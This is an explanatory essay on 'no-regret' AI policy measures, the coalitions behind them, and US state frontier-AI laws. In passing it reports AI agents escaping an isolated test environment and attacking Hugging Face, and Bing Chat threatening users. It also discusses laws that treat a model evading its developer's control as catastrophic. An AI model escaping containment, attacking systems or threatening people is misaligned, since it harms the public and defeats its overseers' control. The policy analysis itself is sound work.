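# No-regret AI measures and catastrophic risk: what a broad coalition secures and what it leaves out

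## What is a no-regret AI measure, and who are the constituencies for it?

A no-regret AI measure is a policy whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks on each of several views of how dangerous AI is. Some people expect the most capable systems to kill people on a very large scale or escape human control. Others regard these fears as speculation and worry about biased hiring software, fraud, and chatbots that harm their users. Defence officials tend to worry about theft by foreign states, and many companies worry about the regulation itself. A no-regret measure is worth having whichever of these people is right, even if AI never comes near causing a catastrophe. US state laws set the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident.

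Five measures come up repeatedly as candidates. Under incident reporting, companies record and share cases in which an AI system caused harm, and sometimes near misses. Whistleblower protection bars companies from punishing staff who report dangers to the authorities. Transparency reports are companies' public accounts of how they manage the risks of their models. Evaluations test what a model can do, including dangerous abilities, and are usually paired with third-party audits, in which an outside body checks whether the company follows its own safety plan or a legal standard. Weight security protects a model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft, since anyone who copies them has the model.

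None of the five measures forbids a company to build or sell anything. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) call such rules process regulation, which limits how developers work, while substantive regulation limits what they may do with their systems. For food, requiring a nutrition label is process regulation, while banning an ingredient is substantive. They list fifteen process measures, including versions of all five, and call them "risk-agnostic", meaning that a government can adopt them without first deciding which AI risks are real. However, their security measure only requires a developer to describe its protections, and actually protecting the weights costs much more.

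### Where the phrase comes from

"No regrets" is a term from climate policy. On 30 January 1989, George H. W. Bush's secretary of state, James Baker, addressed the newly formed Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. He said that governments probably could not wait for certainty before acting, and that the first steps against warming should be justified on their own merits, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *40-Nation Environmental Panel*. Energy efficiency was the standard example. It reduced carbon dioxide emissions, but it also cut oil imports and helped the trade balance, so investing in it would benefit a country even if the warming never came. A climate-history blog, All Our Yesterdays, links the phrase itself to this speech in *Je ne fais rein pour regretter…*. That is thin evidence, but the phrase was certainly in use by 1991,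 when C. Boyden Gray, Bush's White House counsel, and David Rivkin described the administration's proposals in *A "No Regrets" Environmental Policy*.

The standard objection, that no-regret measures are not enough, dates from the time of the speech. The IPCC's chairman, Bert Bolin, told the same newspaper that efficiency was critically important but would not be enough, because fossil fuels supplied 80 to 85 percent of the world's energy and the hard decisions were about replacing them. The Bush administration never made those decisions. It backed away from its early stance as business opposition to strong cuts grew, according to *U.S. Climate Change Policy in the 1980s* (Wampler 2015), a commentary on declassified papers.

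Economists later gave the slogan an exact meaning. The IPCC's *No Regrets Options*, part of its 2001 assessment, defines an option as no-regret if its direct and indirect benefits exceed its costs. By convention, those benefits exclude the climate damage the option prevents, since otherwise every worthwhile climate policy would count as no-regret. The AI version needs the same exclusion. An incident-reporting law is no-regret only if the benefits of finding and fixing ordinary harms exceed its costs, without counting any disaster it averts.

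The IPCC also explained why such options can exist. If an economy uses everything efficiently, any cut in emissions reduces output. A free cut is possible only where a market or institution is failing and a policy can correct the failure for less than the correction is worth. Modellers who assumed an efficient economy therefore found no free cuts, while those who studied actual factories and power plants found some.

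The plausible market failure in AI is missing information. Casper and colleagues cite Microsoft's Bing Chat, which sometimes threatened its users in 2023. Microsoft patched the problem but never published an account of its causes, which other developers could have learned from. They add that lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because the documents could be used against them in court. Anyone who thinks reputation and competition already push companies to disclose enough will see no failure here and will count every reporting rule as a net cost.

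The IPCC text also mentions a broader definition, which would require that a no-regret policy not shut out a better option later, for example through lock-in. The climate literature had not taken this up. A weak AI safety law could easily meet the narrow definition but fail the broader one.

The phrase is also easy to adopt for other purposes. In 2000, *Greenhouse Policy Without Regrets*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, applied it to deregulation. The proposals included "free flight" for airlines, which could save as much as 17 percent of the energy used per flight. The paper's author conceded that such policies might not reduce total emissions significantly.

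### Bets, options and moves without regret

Business strategists use the term more loosely. In *Strategy Under Uncertainty* (1997), Courtney, Kirkland and Viguerie sort a company's moves into big bets, which bring large gains in some futures and large losses in others; options, which are small investments that let the company scale up or pull out later; and no-regrets moves, such as cost-cutting, which pay off whatever happens. They are wary of managers who turn to cost-cutting and quality programmes because the future looks too uncertain, and write that such programmes are valuable but "not substitutes for strategy".

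Planners who face climate change have similar tools. Hallegatte's *Strategies to adapt to an uncertain climate change* distinguishes no-regret strategies from reversible options and safety margins, each of which requires resources that may turn out to be wasted. The World Bank paper *Agreeing on Robust Decisions* (Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues, 2014) addresses "deep uncertainty", in which the parties do not know or cannot agree on how the world works, how likely the outcomes are, or how much each outcome matters. It recommends testing every option under many assumptions first and seeking agreement only on the action, so that people can settle on a policy without sharing reasons for it.

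By these standards, some AI policies called no-regret are really options. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue for "win-win" policies that reduce risk without slowing innovation much: reporting duties, whistleblower channels, government testing of models, and standards for protecting weights. They expect the burden on companies to be negligible and the real cost to fall on taxpayers. But their case assumes that AI as consequential as the industrial revolution may well arrive within about ten years. In a shorter version, Bullock (2026) does not try to persuade readers who are certain that this is hype. To those readers, building government capacity for such an event means paying for insurance they do not want. The same measures are no-regret only with a second justification that would hold without such a transformation. Most of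 the five measures have one, in preventing consumer harm, protecting trade secrets or combating fraud.

### Two tests that are easy to confuse

A no-regret measure is worth taking on every view of the risk. Whether a measure qualifies depends on its consequences, which an analyst can misjudge. A consensus measure is one that several camps in fact support, which is a political matter, and it may or may not be no-regret. The two can differ because, as the IPCC noted for energy, the costs to a private party differ from the costs to society. A company can oppose a rule that benefits the public on any view of AI, and it may be rational to do so.

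Model registration probably passes the first test and fails the second. It requires developers to tell the government about any system whose training exceeds a set cost or amount of computing power. Casper and colleagues argue that the worst outcome is some needless paperwork, while officials learn who is building what. That information has some use even to a regulator who cares only about consumers or competition, because it shows which developers to ask. Yet of the seven jurisdictions Casper and colleagues compared in February 2025, only China, the EU and South Korea required registration.

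The main objection to registration is that the information it gathers can later support stricter rules or lawsuits. Bullock grants that, to a libertarian, the approach may look like giving the government a new tool and trusting it not to invent reasons to use it. Casper and colleagues reply that if stricter rules do follow, it will be because the evidence persuaded people. That is a good answer for the public, but it offers little reassurance to a company that expects the evidence to be persuasive.

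The reverse case is a duty to test models for an undefined "severe risk". All four camps can endorse testing in general, and the vague term makes agreement easier because each can read its own fear into it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a security policy think tank, found this flaw in a proposed federal framework for the most capable models, which based evaluation duties, whistleblower rights and liability on "severe risk" without defining it. There is no agreed method for evaluating loss of control, cyber abilities or weapons-related abilities. The framework left CAISI, a US government testing body, to develop the methods later with the companies being tested.

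A sceptic would expect such a law to produce only paperwork. Someone worried about catastrophe may think it worse than no law, because officials could rely on a pass that means very little. So a measure that almost anyone would vote for can fail on at least two views of the risk. Lawmakers also can't count on definitions being settled later. The institute points out that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of which incidents companies must report.

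People can also agree on a label more than on a policy. In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) asked Congress for a voluntary hub for AI incident reports. Two years later, after AI agents had broken out of their test environments, Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) called voluntary reports insufficient and demanded mandatory ones. Both proposals are called incident reporting, but a company might well welcome the voluntary version and fight the mandatory one.

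### The four constituencies

A constituency is an organised group that will work to get a policy adopted or to defend it, not just people who approve of it in an opinion poll. The difference matters because a law with broad approval but no constituency tends to weaken over time.

The ethics and consumer-protection camp includes privacy and civil-rights organisations, many academics, and research groups such as the AI Now Institute. Its members fear that discrimination, misinformation and harmful products will hurt people who have little say in how companies use AI on them. They want government to require disclosure and ensure that someone can be held accountable.

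Industry contains at least two groups. The first is frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly committed to risk assessments and staged releases. A law requiring the same measures adds little to their burden and also binds less careful rivals. The second group, investors and smaller firms, fears rules based on hypothetical harms. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that lawmakers should leave the existing regime alone until they understand what risk AI adds to that of ordinary computing. Both groups want a small number of uniform rules.

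The national-security camp consists of defence and intelligence agencies and think tanks such as the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. It fears that foreign actors will steal models and that people will use AI for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons. It wants government to see what the laboratories have, preferably before adversaries do.

Advocates of catastrophe prevention, among them the Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, fear mass death and AI that humans can no longer control. They want the most far-reaching measures of any camp. The Future Society (2026) devoted the closed-door sessions of its 2025 Athens Roundtable to incident prevention and preparedness, which most of the other camps could have supported, and to how to establish "measurable and enforceable red line thresholds", limits that no developer may cross.

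The camps' concerns overlap. Wei and Heim, who study incident reporting, define it as covering both safety-related and rights-related events. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank concerned with extreme risks, stressed the novel harms of frontier AI when it urged its government to collect incident reports. It also listed bias, discrimination and harm from AI companions, according to UKAuthority's *Thinktank advocates reporting system for AI incidents*.

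California deliberately tried the broad approach. Governor Gavin Newsom requested *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) after vetoing a stricter bill. The report recommended transparency, whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and incident reporting as a way to protect consumers, use industry's expertise and reward good safety practice at the same time. The draft's reviewers included Yoshua Bengio, who has warned of extreme risks; Arvind Narayanan, who considers estimates of such risks meaningless; and Janet Napolitano, a former US secretary of homeland security.

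Each camp has its own reason to want each of the five measures:

| Measure | Ethics and consumer protection | Industry | National security | Catastrophe prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | A record of harm to users | Lessons from rivals' failures | Early word of attacks and misuse | Near misses caught before a disaster |
| Whistleblower protection | Exposure of hidden bias | Problems raised before they become scandals | A safe channel for security lapses | Warnings from inside closed laboratories |
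| Transparency reports | Facts for consumers and regulators | Credit for good practice | A view of private research | Safety promises that outsiders can check |
| Evaluations and audits | Independent checks on company claims | Customers' trust | Knowledge of cyber and weapons abilities | Proof of danger before release |
| Weight security | Fewer stolen copies without safeguards | Protection of a costly asset | Denial of models to foreign states | No dangerous copies beyond recall |

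These reasons vary widely in strength. Security agencies and developers would press for weight security even if nobody else cared about it, while ethics groups benefit only indirectly. Industry's reason for supporting whistleblower protection is the weakest of the twenty. Experts who contributed to *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) thought such protection useful across all areas of risk, and some thought it especially effective against bias and misinformation. Several also asked for safeguards to protect trade secrets and prevent abuse, and companies are unlikely to support protection that goes beyond those limits.

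### Enough protection, or the easy part of it?

Several camps want these measures, and one view is that the measures secure most of the protection against catastrophe that law can provide. Officials cannot act on a danger they cannot see, and evidence from reports and tests may persuade people whom argument has not. Bullock adds that even someone who wants strict rules now should prefer such measures to the status quo.

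On the opposing view, the shared measures leave the decisive provisions without broad support. A test may show that a model is dangerous, but it gives nobody the power to stop its release. Only the catastrophe camp makes that power its top priority. Once the other three constituencies have the measures they wanted, the catastrophe camp must seek that power, the hardest provision to win, on its own.

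Climate scientists and economists faced the same choice early on. The *Summary for Policymakers* of the IPCC's 1995 assessment found significant no-regret opportunities in most countries, and also found that risk aversion and the scale of possible damage gave good grounds "for action beyond no regrets". No-regret measures may achieve less by themselves in AI than in climate policy, because an efficient furnace cuts emissions without further help, while an incident report prevents nothing until somebody acts on it. Whether AI policy should also go beyond no-regret measures depends on how much risk they remove by themselves, which a simple numerical model can help to estimate, and on whether adopting them makes more demanding laws easier or harder to pass.

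## Can camps that disagree about AI risk agree on policy?

People often accept the same rule for different reasons. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement, and his *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) describes how lawyers and judges reach one. They agree on the result and a fairly narrow explanation for it, and leave the underlying principle open. If they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more specific. Two judges might both hold a factory liable for a chemical spill, one because liability deters carelessness and the other because the victims deserve compensation, and they can rule without choosing between these reasons. In his Tanner Lectures, *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Sunstein extended the idea from courts to democratic discussion.

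A law that protects whistleblowers at AI companies can work the same way. A civil-rights lawyer may want staff to expose biased products, while someone who fears catastrophe wants them to report a dangerous model. The two only have to agree on which disclosures the law protects, who receives them, and what happens to an employer who retaliates.

People can also agree on words while leaving open what they mean in practice. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007), Sunstein contrasted agreement on abstract formulas, such as freedom of speech, with agreement on particular doctrines and practices. Abstract formulas help people with deep differences write a constitution, but they are riskier in an AI statute. For example, the proposed federal framework does not define "severe risk", which would leave an agency to settle the dispute that legislators avoided.

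### The proposal for AI policy and its limits

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas (2021) applied Sunstein's idea of incompletely theorized agreements to AI. They saw a loose divide between people who work on present problems, such as algorithmic bias, and people who worry about much more capable systems in the long term. They argued that officials who see the two groups quarrel may treat them as rival interest groups, whereas a united front would have more influence. Stix and Maas recommended incompletely theorized agreements when the disagreement looks unlikely to end soon and some shared practical problem is urgent.

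Stix and Maas support their case for unity with examples from the history of other technologies. Biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 set shared standards for work on recombinant DNA. Scientists who opposed missile defence stayed united on concrete goals and prepared the ground for the 1972 treaty that limited it. In nanotechnology, a public quarrel between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley in 2003 left the public with a caricature of the field. Stix and Maas chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often unity works. The missile scientists are also an awkward precedent for camps that disagree, since shared opposition to missile defence brought them together.

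Stix and Maas suggested four areas for agreement: military AI, disinformation, protection against surveillance and manipulation, and norms for publishing research that others could misuse. One group can worry about the damage disinformation does to public debate now, and the other about whether a misinformed society could handle more powerful systems later.

Stix and Maas acknowledged that such an agreement has limits. Because the parties never examine their disagreement, they do not know how far their agreement extends, and it may break down suddenly as AI changes. It is also a stopgap. Two groups that rush to agree on policy X may cut short the conversation that would have led both to prefer policy Y. A careless agreement may cover only values such as "responsible AI development". Stix and Maas considered this the worst result, because the groups would stop debating their principles and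 gain no policy in return. They added that their proposal assumes AI policy is urgent, which a sceptic may deny.

For catastrophe prevention, the most important worry is that an early agreement on one measure, such as a disclosure law, could use up the attention needed for another, such as a power to stop a dangerous model. Agreeing on policy without settling principles also gets around only disagreement about reasons, not disagreement about the result. Ethics and safety researchers may well differ mainly over reasons, but a company that opposes mandatory audits disagrees with the result.

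A recent example is Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay of November 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, expect AI to transform the world radically within about ten years. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expect gradual change like that brought by electricity. At a workshop in July 2025, some of them spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near term and found none. With Nicholas Carlini, who wrote the essay's first draft, they agreed that developers should have to disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors should evaluate systems during and after training, that whistleblowers need stronger protection, and that governments should build the expertise to follow the industry.

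Neither side gave up its forecast, and the policies are more specific than "responsible AI". But the essay does not cover thresholds, penalties or who pays, which organised interests usually fight over. The agreement also may not last. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect controls other than alignment (training AI to act on human values) to fail as systems become increasingly superhuman. Their median dates for AI that can do virtually everything as well as top humans ranged from 2030 to 2035. If they are right, they will soon want much stronger measures than Narayanan and Kapoor have endorsed.

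### How often ethics and safety researchers engage with each other

Six people who chose to write together are an unusual sample. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) instead examines 3,555 research papers on AI ethics and AI safety. The 1,775 ethics papers are all those published since 2018 at the field's two main conferences, AIES and FAccT. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh extended an existing collection with work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including preprints, for a total of 1,780. They stopped collecting papers on 9 July 2025.

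A language model, GPT-6 Luna, then gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. Engagement measures how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions. Integration measures how far it combines the concerns or methods of both fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted a score of 3 or 4 as high and sorted the papers into four modes according to whether each score was high or low. They left out 19 papers whose full text was not online.

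| Mode | Engagement | Integration | What such a paper does | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | Stays within its own field | 3,373 (95.4%) |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | Places both fields' concerns side by side without discussing the tension | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | Defines a joint problem and faces the disagreements | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | Rejects the other field's framing | 32 |

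The 95.4 percent includes both papers that never refer to the other field and papers that refer to it without engaging. The first group makes up about 75 percent of ethics papers and 60 percent of safety papers, and the second another 21 and 34 percent. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scores cannot detect a refusal, so the figure does not measure hostility. A paper on a narrow technical bug may never mention discrimination because it was not relevant.

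They checked 272 papers by hand. At first, their agreement with the model was only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where those reasons persuaded them, so the higher figures are not an independent check. The finding that most papers are disengaged is probably right, but the counts of 72, 59 and 32 are much less certain.

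Among the papers that engage with the other side, ethics papers are more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront it (1.48 percent versus 0.34 percent), while safety papers more often place the two sets of concerns side by side or bridge them.

The fields nevertheless work on many of the same problems, including opaque systems, unreliable benchmarks, undocumented training data, malicious use and weak governance, though they approach them differently. Ethics researchers mostly see governance as a way to assign liability and hold people to account, while safety researchers mostly see it as a way to make systems robust. Among the 163 papers outside the disengaged group, about three quarters from each field discuss what evidence a safety claim needs. That is encouraging for model evaluations and audits, because researchers in both fields distrust safety claims that developers make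 without evidence.

The pattern for public oversight is less encouraging. Thirteen of the 38 safety papers in the bridging group discuss oversight, including auditing and incident reporting, but only one of the 21 ethics papers in that group does, compared with seven of the 26 confrontational ethics papers. So in this small sample, ethics researchers who write about oversight mostly do so while attacking the safety field's framing. The existing links between the fields also depend on few papers, as *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2026) found that 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the connections.

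A study of papers provides little evidence about political coalitions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out funding, lobbying and relations between the two communities, and they acknowledge that these may be the main causes of confrontation. Their data also cover only two of the four constituencies, since companies and defence agencies do not present their positions at FAccT. Researchers who never cite each other can still support the same bill, and organisations can sign a joint letter, as a coalition did to the US Senate in September 2026. Surveys that ask experts to rate particular measures give more direct evidence of whether the camps can agree on policy.

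The limited political evidence looks more encouraging than the citation data. *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, an opinion piece in the AI policy publication Transformer, argues that both communities supported the EU AI Act and the US executive order on AI, and that technology companies gain when they quarrel. The piece advocates cooperation, so it may make the camps look closer than they were.

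### Does talk of extinction draw concern away from present harms?

Many on the ethics side suspect that cooperation does harm. When prominent technologists called for a pause in AI development in 2023, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute said that the focus on hypothetical, long-term risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now", as quoted in AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*. If that focus does displace concern about present harms, ethics groups weaken their own cause when they endorse it.

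Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third, all between February and June 2024. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated AI's ability to cause certain outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how large their impact would be.

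Headlines about existential risk raised concern about it. Ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, although the increase in the third study was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In every group, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely.

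In the second study, however, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed significance after correction (p = 0.051). The third study, which Hoes and Gilardi designed partly as a replication, found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, indistinguishable from zero. No outside team appears to have repeated the experiments.

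They are good evidence against the simple version of the distraction claim, in which frightening headlines make people forget about bias. The political version is harder to test. Survey participants can rate both kinds of harm highly, but legislatures have limited time for hearings and regulators have limited staff. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, whose work features in the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible, a claim that a survey of the public cannot refute. Hoes drew the modest conclusion in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

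### What each side fears from an alliance

The response to the 2023 pause letter shows that people can agree on policies and still refuse an alliance. The letter came from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, and cited a paper on the dangers of large language models known as "Stochastic Parrots". Four of the researchers who wrote the paper agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed those recommendations, according to DP Tribune's *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they asked for regulation on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, objected in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign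 citing their research* that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters.

People who signed the letter had to endorse a theory of AI risk along with the recommendations. An incompletely theorized agreement would have kept only the recommendations, which answers part of the objection. But the reasons for a law tend to shape its text. A statute written around catastrophes can require careful reports on them and none on a biased hiring system, so ethics groups that support such a bill without securing their own definitions may get very little from it.

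Advocates of catastrophe prevention also reply on the merits. *Big bang, low bar*, a response to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday, applies the risk-management principle that the worse an outcome would be, the less probable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. *More evidence x-risk amplifies action against current AI* offers an argument that does not depend on the probability. If developers must show they have taken reasonable precautions, people don't need to agree on the odds of disaster, because a developer whose system is plainly harmless should be able to show this easily. This probably underestimates the paperwork, but it explains how a sceptic could accept the rule.

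Some catastrophe advocates worry that cooperation will dilute their message. *Conflationary Alliances* describes groups that hold together only because their members use one word in different senses, and warns that big-tent politics tends to produce them. If "AI safety" means fewer offensive chatbots to one member and human survival to another, they can campaign together for years without noticing. Advocates who think only drastic measures, such as an international pause, would help would gain little from such an alliance. They need people to understand why they are worried, and talk of present harms may make that harder.

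The evidence on which message works is mixed. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children mobilised people most and those about existential risk least. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, reports the opposite experience with British politicians. The campaign group ControlAI ignored advice to stress current issues, briefed more than 150 lawmakers in little more than a year, and won the support of 112 for a campaign on binding regulation, extinction risk and superintelligence. The two findings are compatible because a small group of lawmakers can come to understand an unfamiliar risk in private briefings, while a mass campaign has to start from what people already care about. Backing a campaign is also much easier for a lawmaker than voting for a bill that companies oppose.

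Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues for a broad coalition on the grounds that hedged demands for a conditional pause can rally only so many people. Leicht disagrees in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, arguing that useful safety policies keep changing with the competitiveness of Chinese models and the balance between training and running models, while a mass movement is slow to change its demands. His objection applies more to rules tied to a particular amount of training compute than to audits and whistleblower protection, which remain useful under many technical conditions.

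## What do transparency reports, evaluations and audits secure?

Three US states have turned some of this common ground into law. California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. New York followed in December with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. All three require the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. None of them sets a level of danger at which a developer must stop.

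### The three state laws

The laws cover very few companies. According to a comparison by the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the laws share nearly all their core duties and the same two thresholds. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company that trains one and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting its affiliates, is a "large frontier developer" and must meet the full set of duties. In California and Illinois, a smaller company that crosses the computing threshold has fewer duties, and the main fines do not apply to it.

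The threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage is only part of the laws' definition of catastrophic risk. The risk must also be foreseeable and material, and the incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The definition also excludes biased hiring software and chatbots that harm their users one at a time.

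New York adopted these definitions in March 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments aligning its act with California's. The legislature had passed a stricter bill, and Hochul objected in her signing memorandum that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Descriptions of the law therefore differ. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives New York's threshold as 100 people, with a minimum of $100 million in computing costs, but those figures appear to come from the text before the amendments.

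| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025, amended 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Large developers publish | Safety framework and a report on each new model | The same | The same, plus a summary and redacted copy of each audit |
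| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | The same as New York, plus $1,000 a day for failures in a yearly registration |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |

The safety framework describes how a company decides whether a model has dangerous abilities and what it does if so. It also covers how the company protects unreleased weights, how it uses outside assessors, and the risk from models it runs only internally. The company must review the framework every year and publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

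A transparency report accompanies each new or substantially modified model. It gives basic facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and how much outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if they describe what kind of information they removed and why.

Developers must also send state emergency officials a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risk from internal use of their models. California and Illinois exempt these summaries from their public-records laws, so the public learns least about unreleased models.

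John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, compares the three laws and treats transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as their common ground. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) compares nine regimes, including the EU's code of practice and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine require a developer to write a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. CSIS also found that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did became law.

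Leicht's objection to rules that depend on training compute applies to all three laws. A developer that uses a better algorithm to get dangerous abilities with less compute can stay under the threshold and have no duties under these laws for that model. But a broad definition burdens fairly harmless models, as Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) points out. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk and require another law. From January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

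### How publishing a plan could prevent a disaster

A staff analysis for the California Legislature (2025) called SB 53 "very light-touch" and described transparency as the bill's means of ensuring safety. The reasoning is roughly that a company commits in writing to test its models and to take certain steps if they prove dangerous, and that researchers, journalists, customers and rivals compare the commitment with what the company does. If it breaks its plan or misleads people about it, the state attorney general can sue. On this reasoning, managers who expect such scrutiny will keep tests and safeguards that they might otherwise cut when a competitor is about to release something.

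The major developers had already published frameworks voluntarily, but a company could ignore its framework without breaching any rule specific to AI. The laws now make failing to follow it a violation, and they require large developers that never published a framework to write one.

But what these measures secure depends on what the company chose to promise. The statutes list topics that a framework must address but set no minimum for any of them. A company could, for example, promise to add safeguards once a model can design a new pathogen with no human help. It would then comply fully even if it released, without safeguards, a model that could guide an amateur through making a known pathogen. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the act, contains the phrase "due care" only in the opening findings, where legislators write that safety will depend partly on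 it, and no operative clause requires it.

A company can also weaken its plan, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification. Having to justify the change limits this loophole, because it gives critics a record they can use. But the company can announce the change up to 30 days after making it, and the affected model may be on sale by then.

Punishment is the weakest part of the law. The ban on misleading claims exempts statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. Only the attorney general can seek fines, and a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of even the smallest company that counts as a large developer. Embarrassment probably matters more than the money. A company that makes exact promises takes on more legal risk than one that only promises to consider things, so without a minimum standard the law gives lawyers a reason to make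 frameworks vaguer.

Companies' safety frameworks were already vague before any of these laws took effect. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' published frameworks for SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic. A company that adopted all the best practices found among its peers would have scored 54 percent, so companies could have made up much of the shortfall.

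The details matter more than the totals for the legal question. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing major steps, including pausing development. Several measured their risk relative to their competitors' risk, which would let the whole industry lower its standards together. Some later versions weakened commitments without clearly explaining why. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks worked better as internal tools for companies than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account.

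Their scores should be read with some caution. They reflect what a company has written, and it may do more or less than that. The scoring involved judgement, and nuclear power is a demanding benchmark for such a young industry. Companies may also have since rewritten their frameworks with SB 53 in mind. Even so, wording such as "may consider" makes a framework hard to violate, and Stelling and colleagues noted that it remained legally unclear what would count as a violation under SB 53.

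A lawsuit is testing whether a state can punish a broken safety promise. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment that should have been isolated and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, while failing to follow its own internal policies. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesman replied that every major laboratory has identified the same challenge and that the company has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

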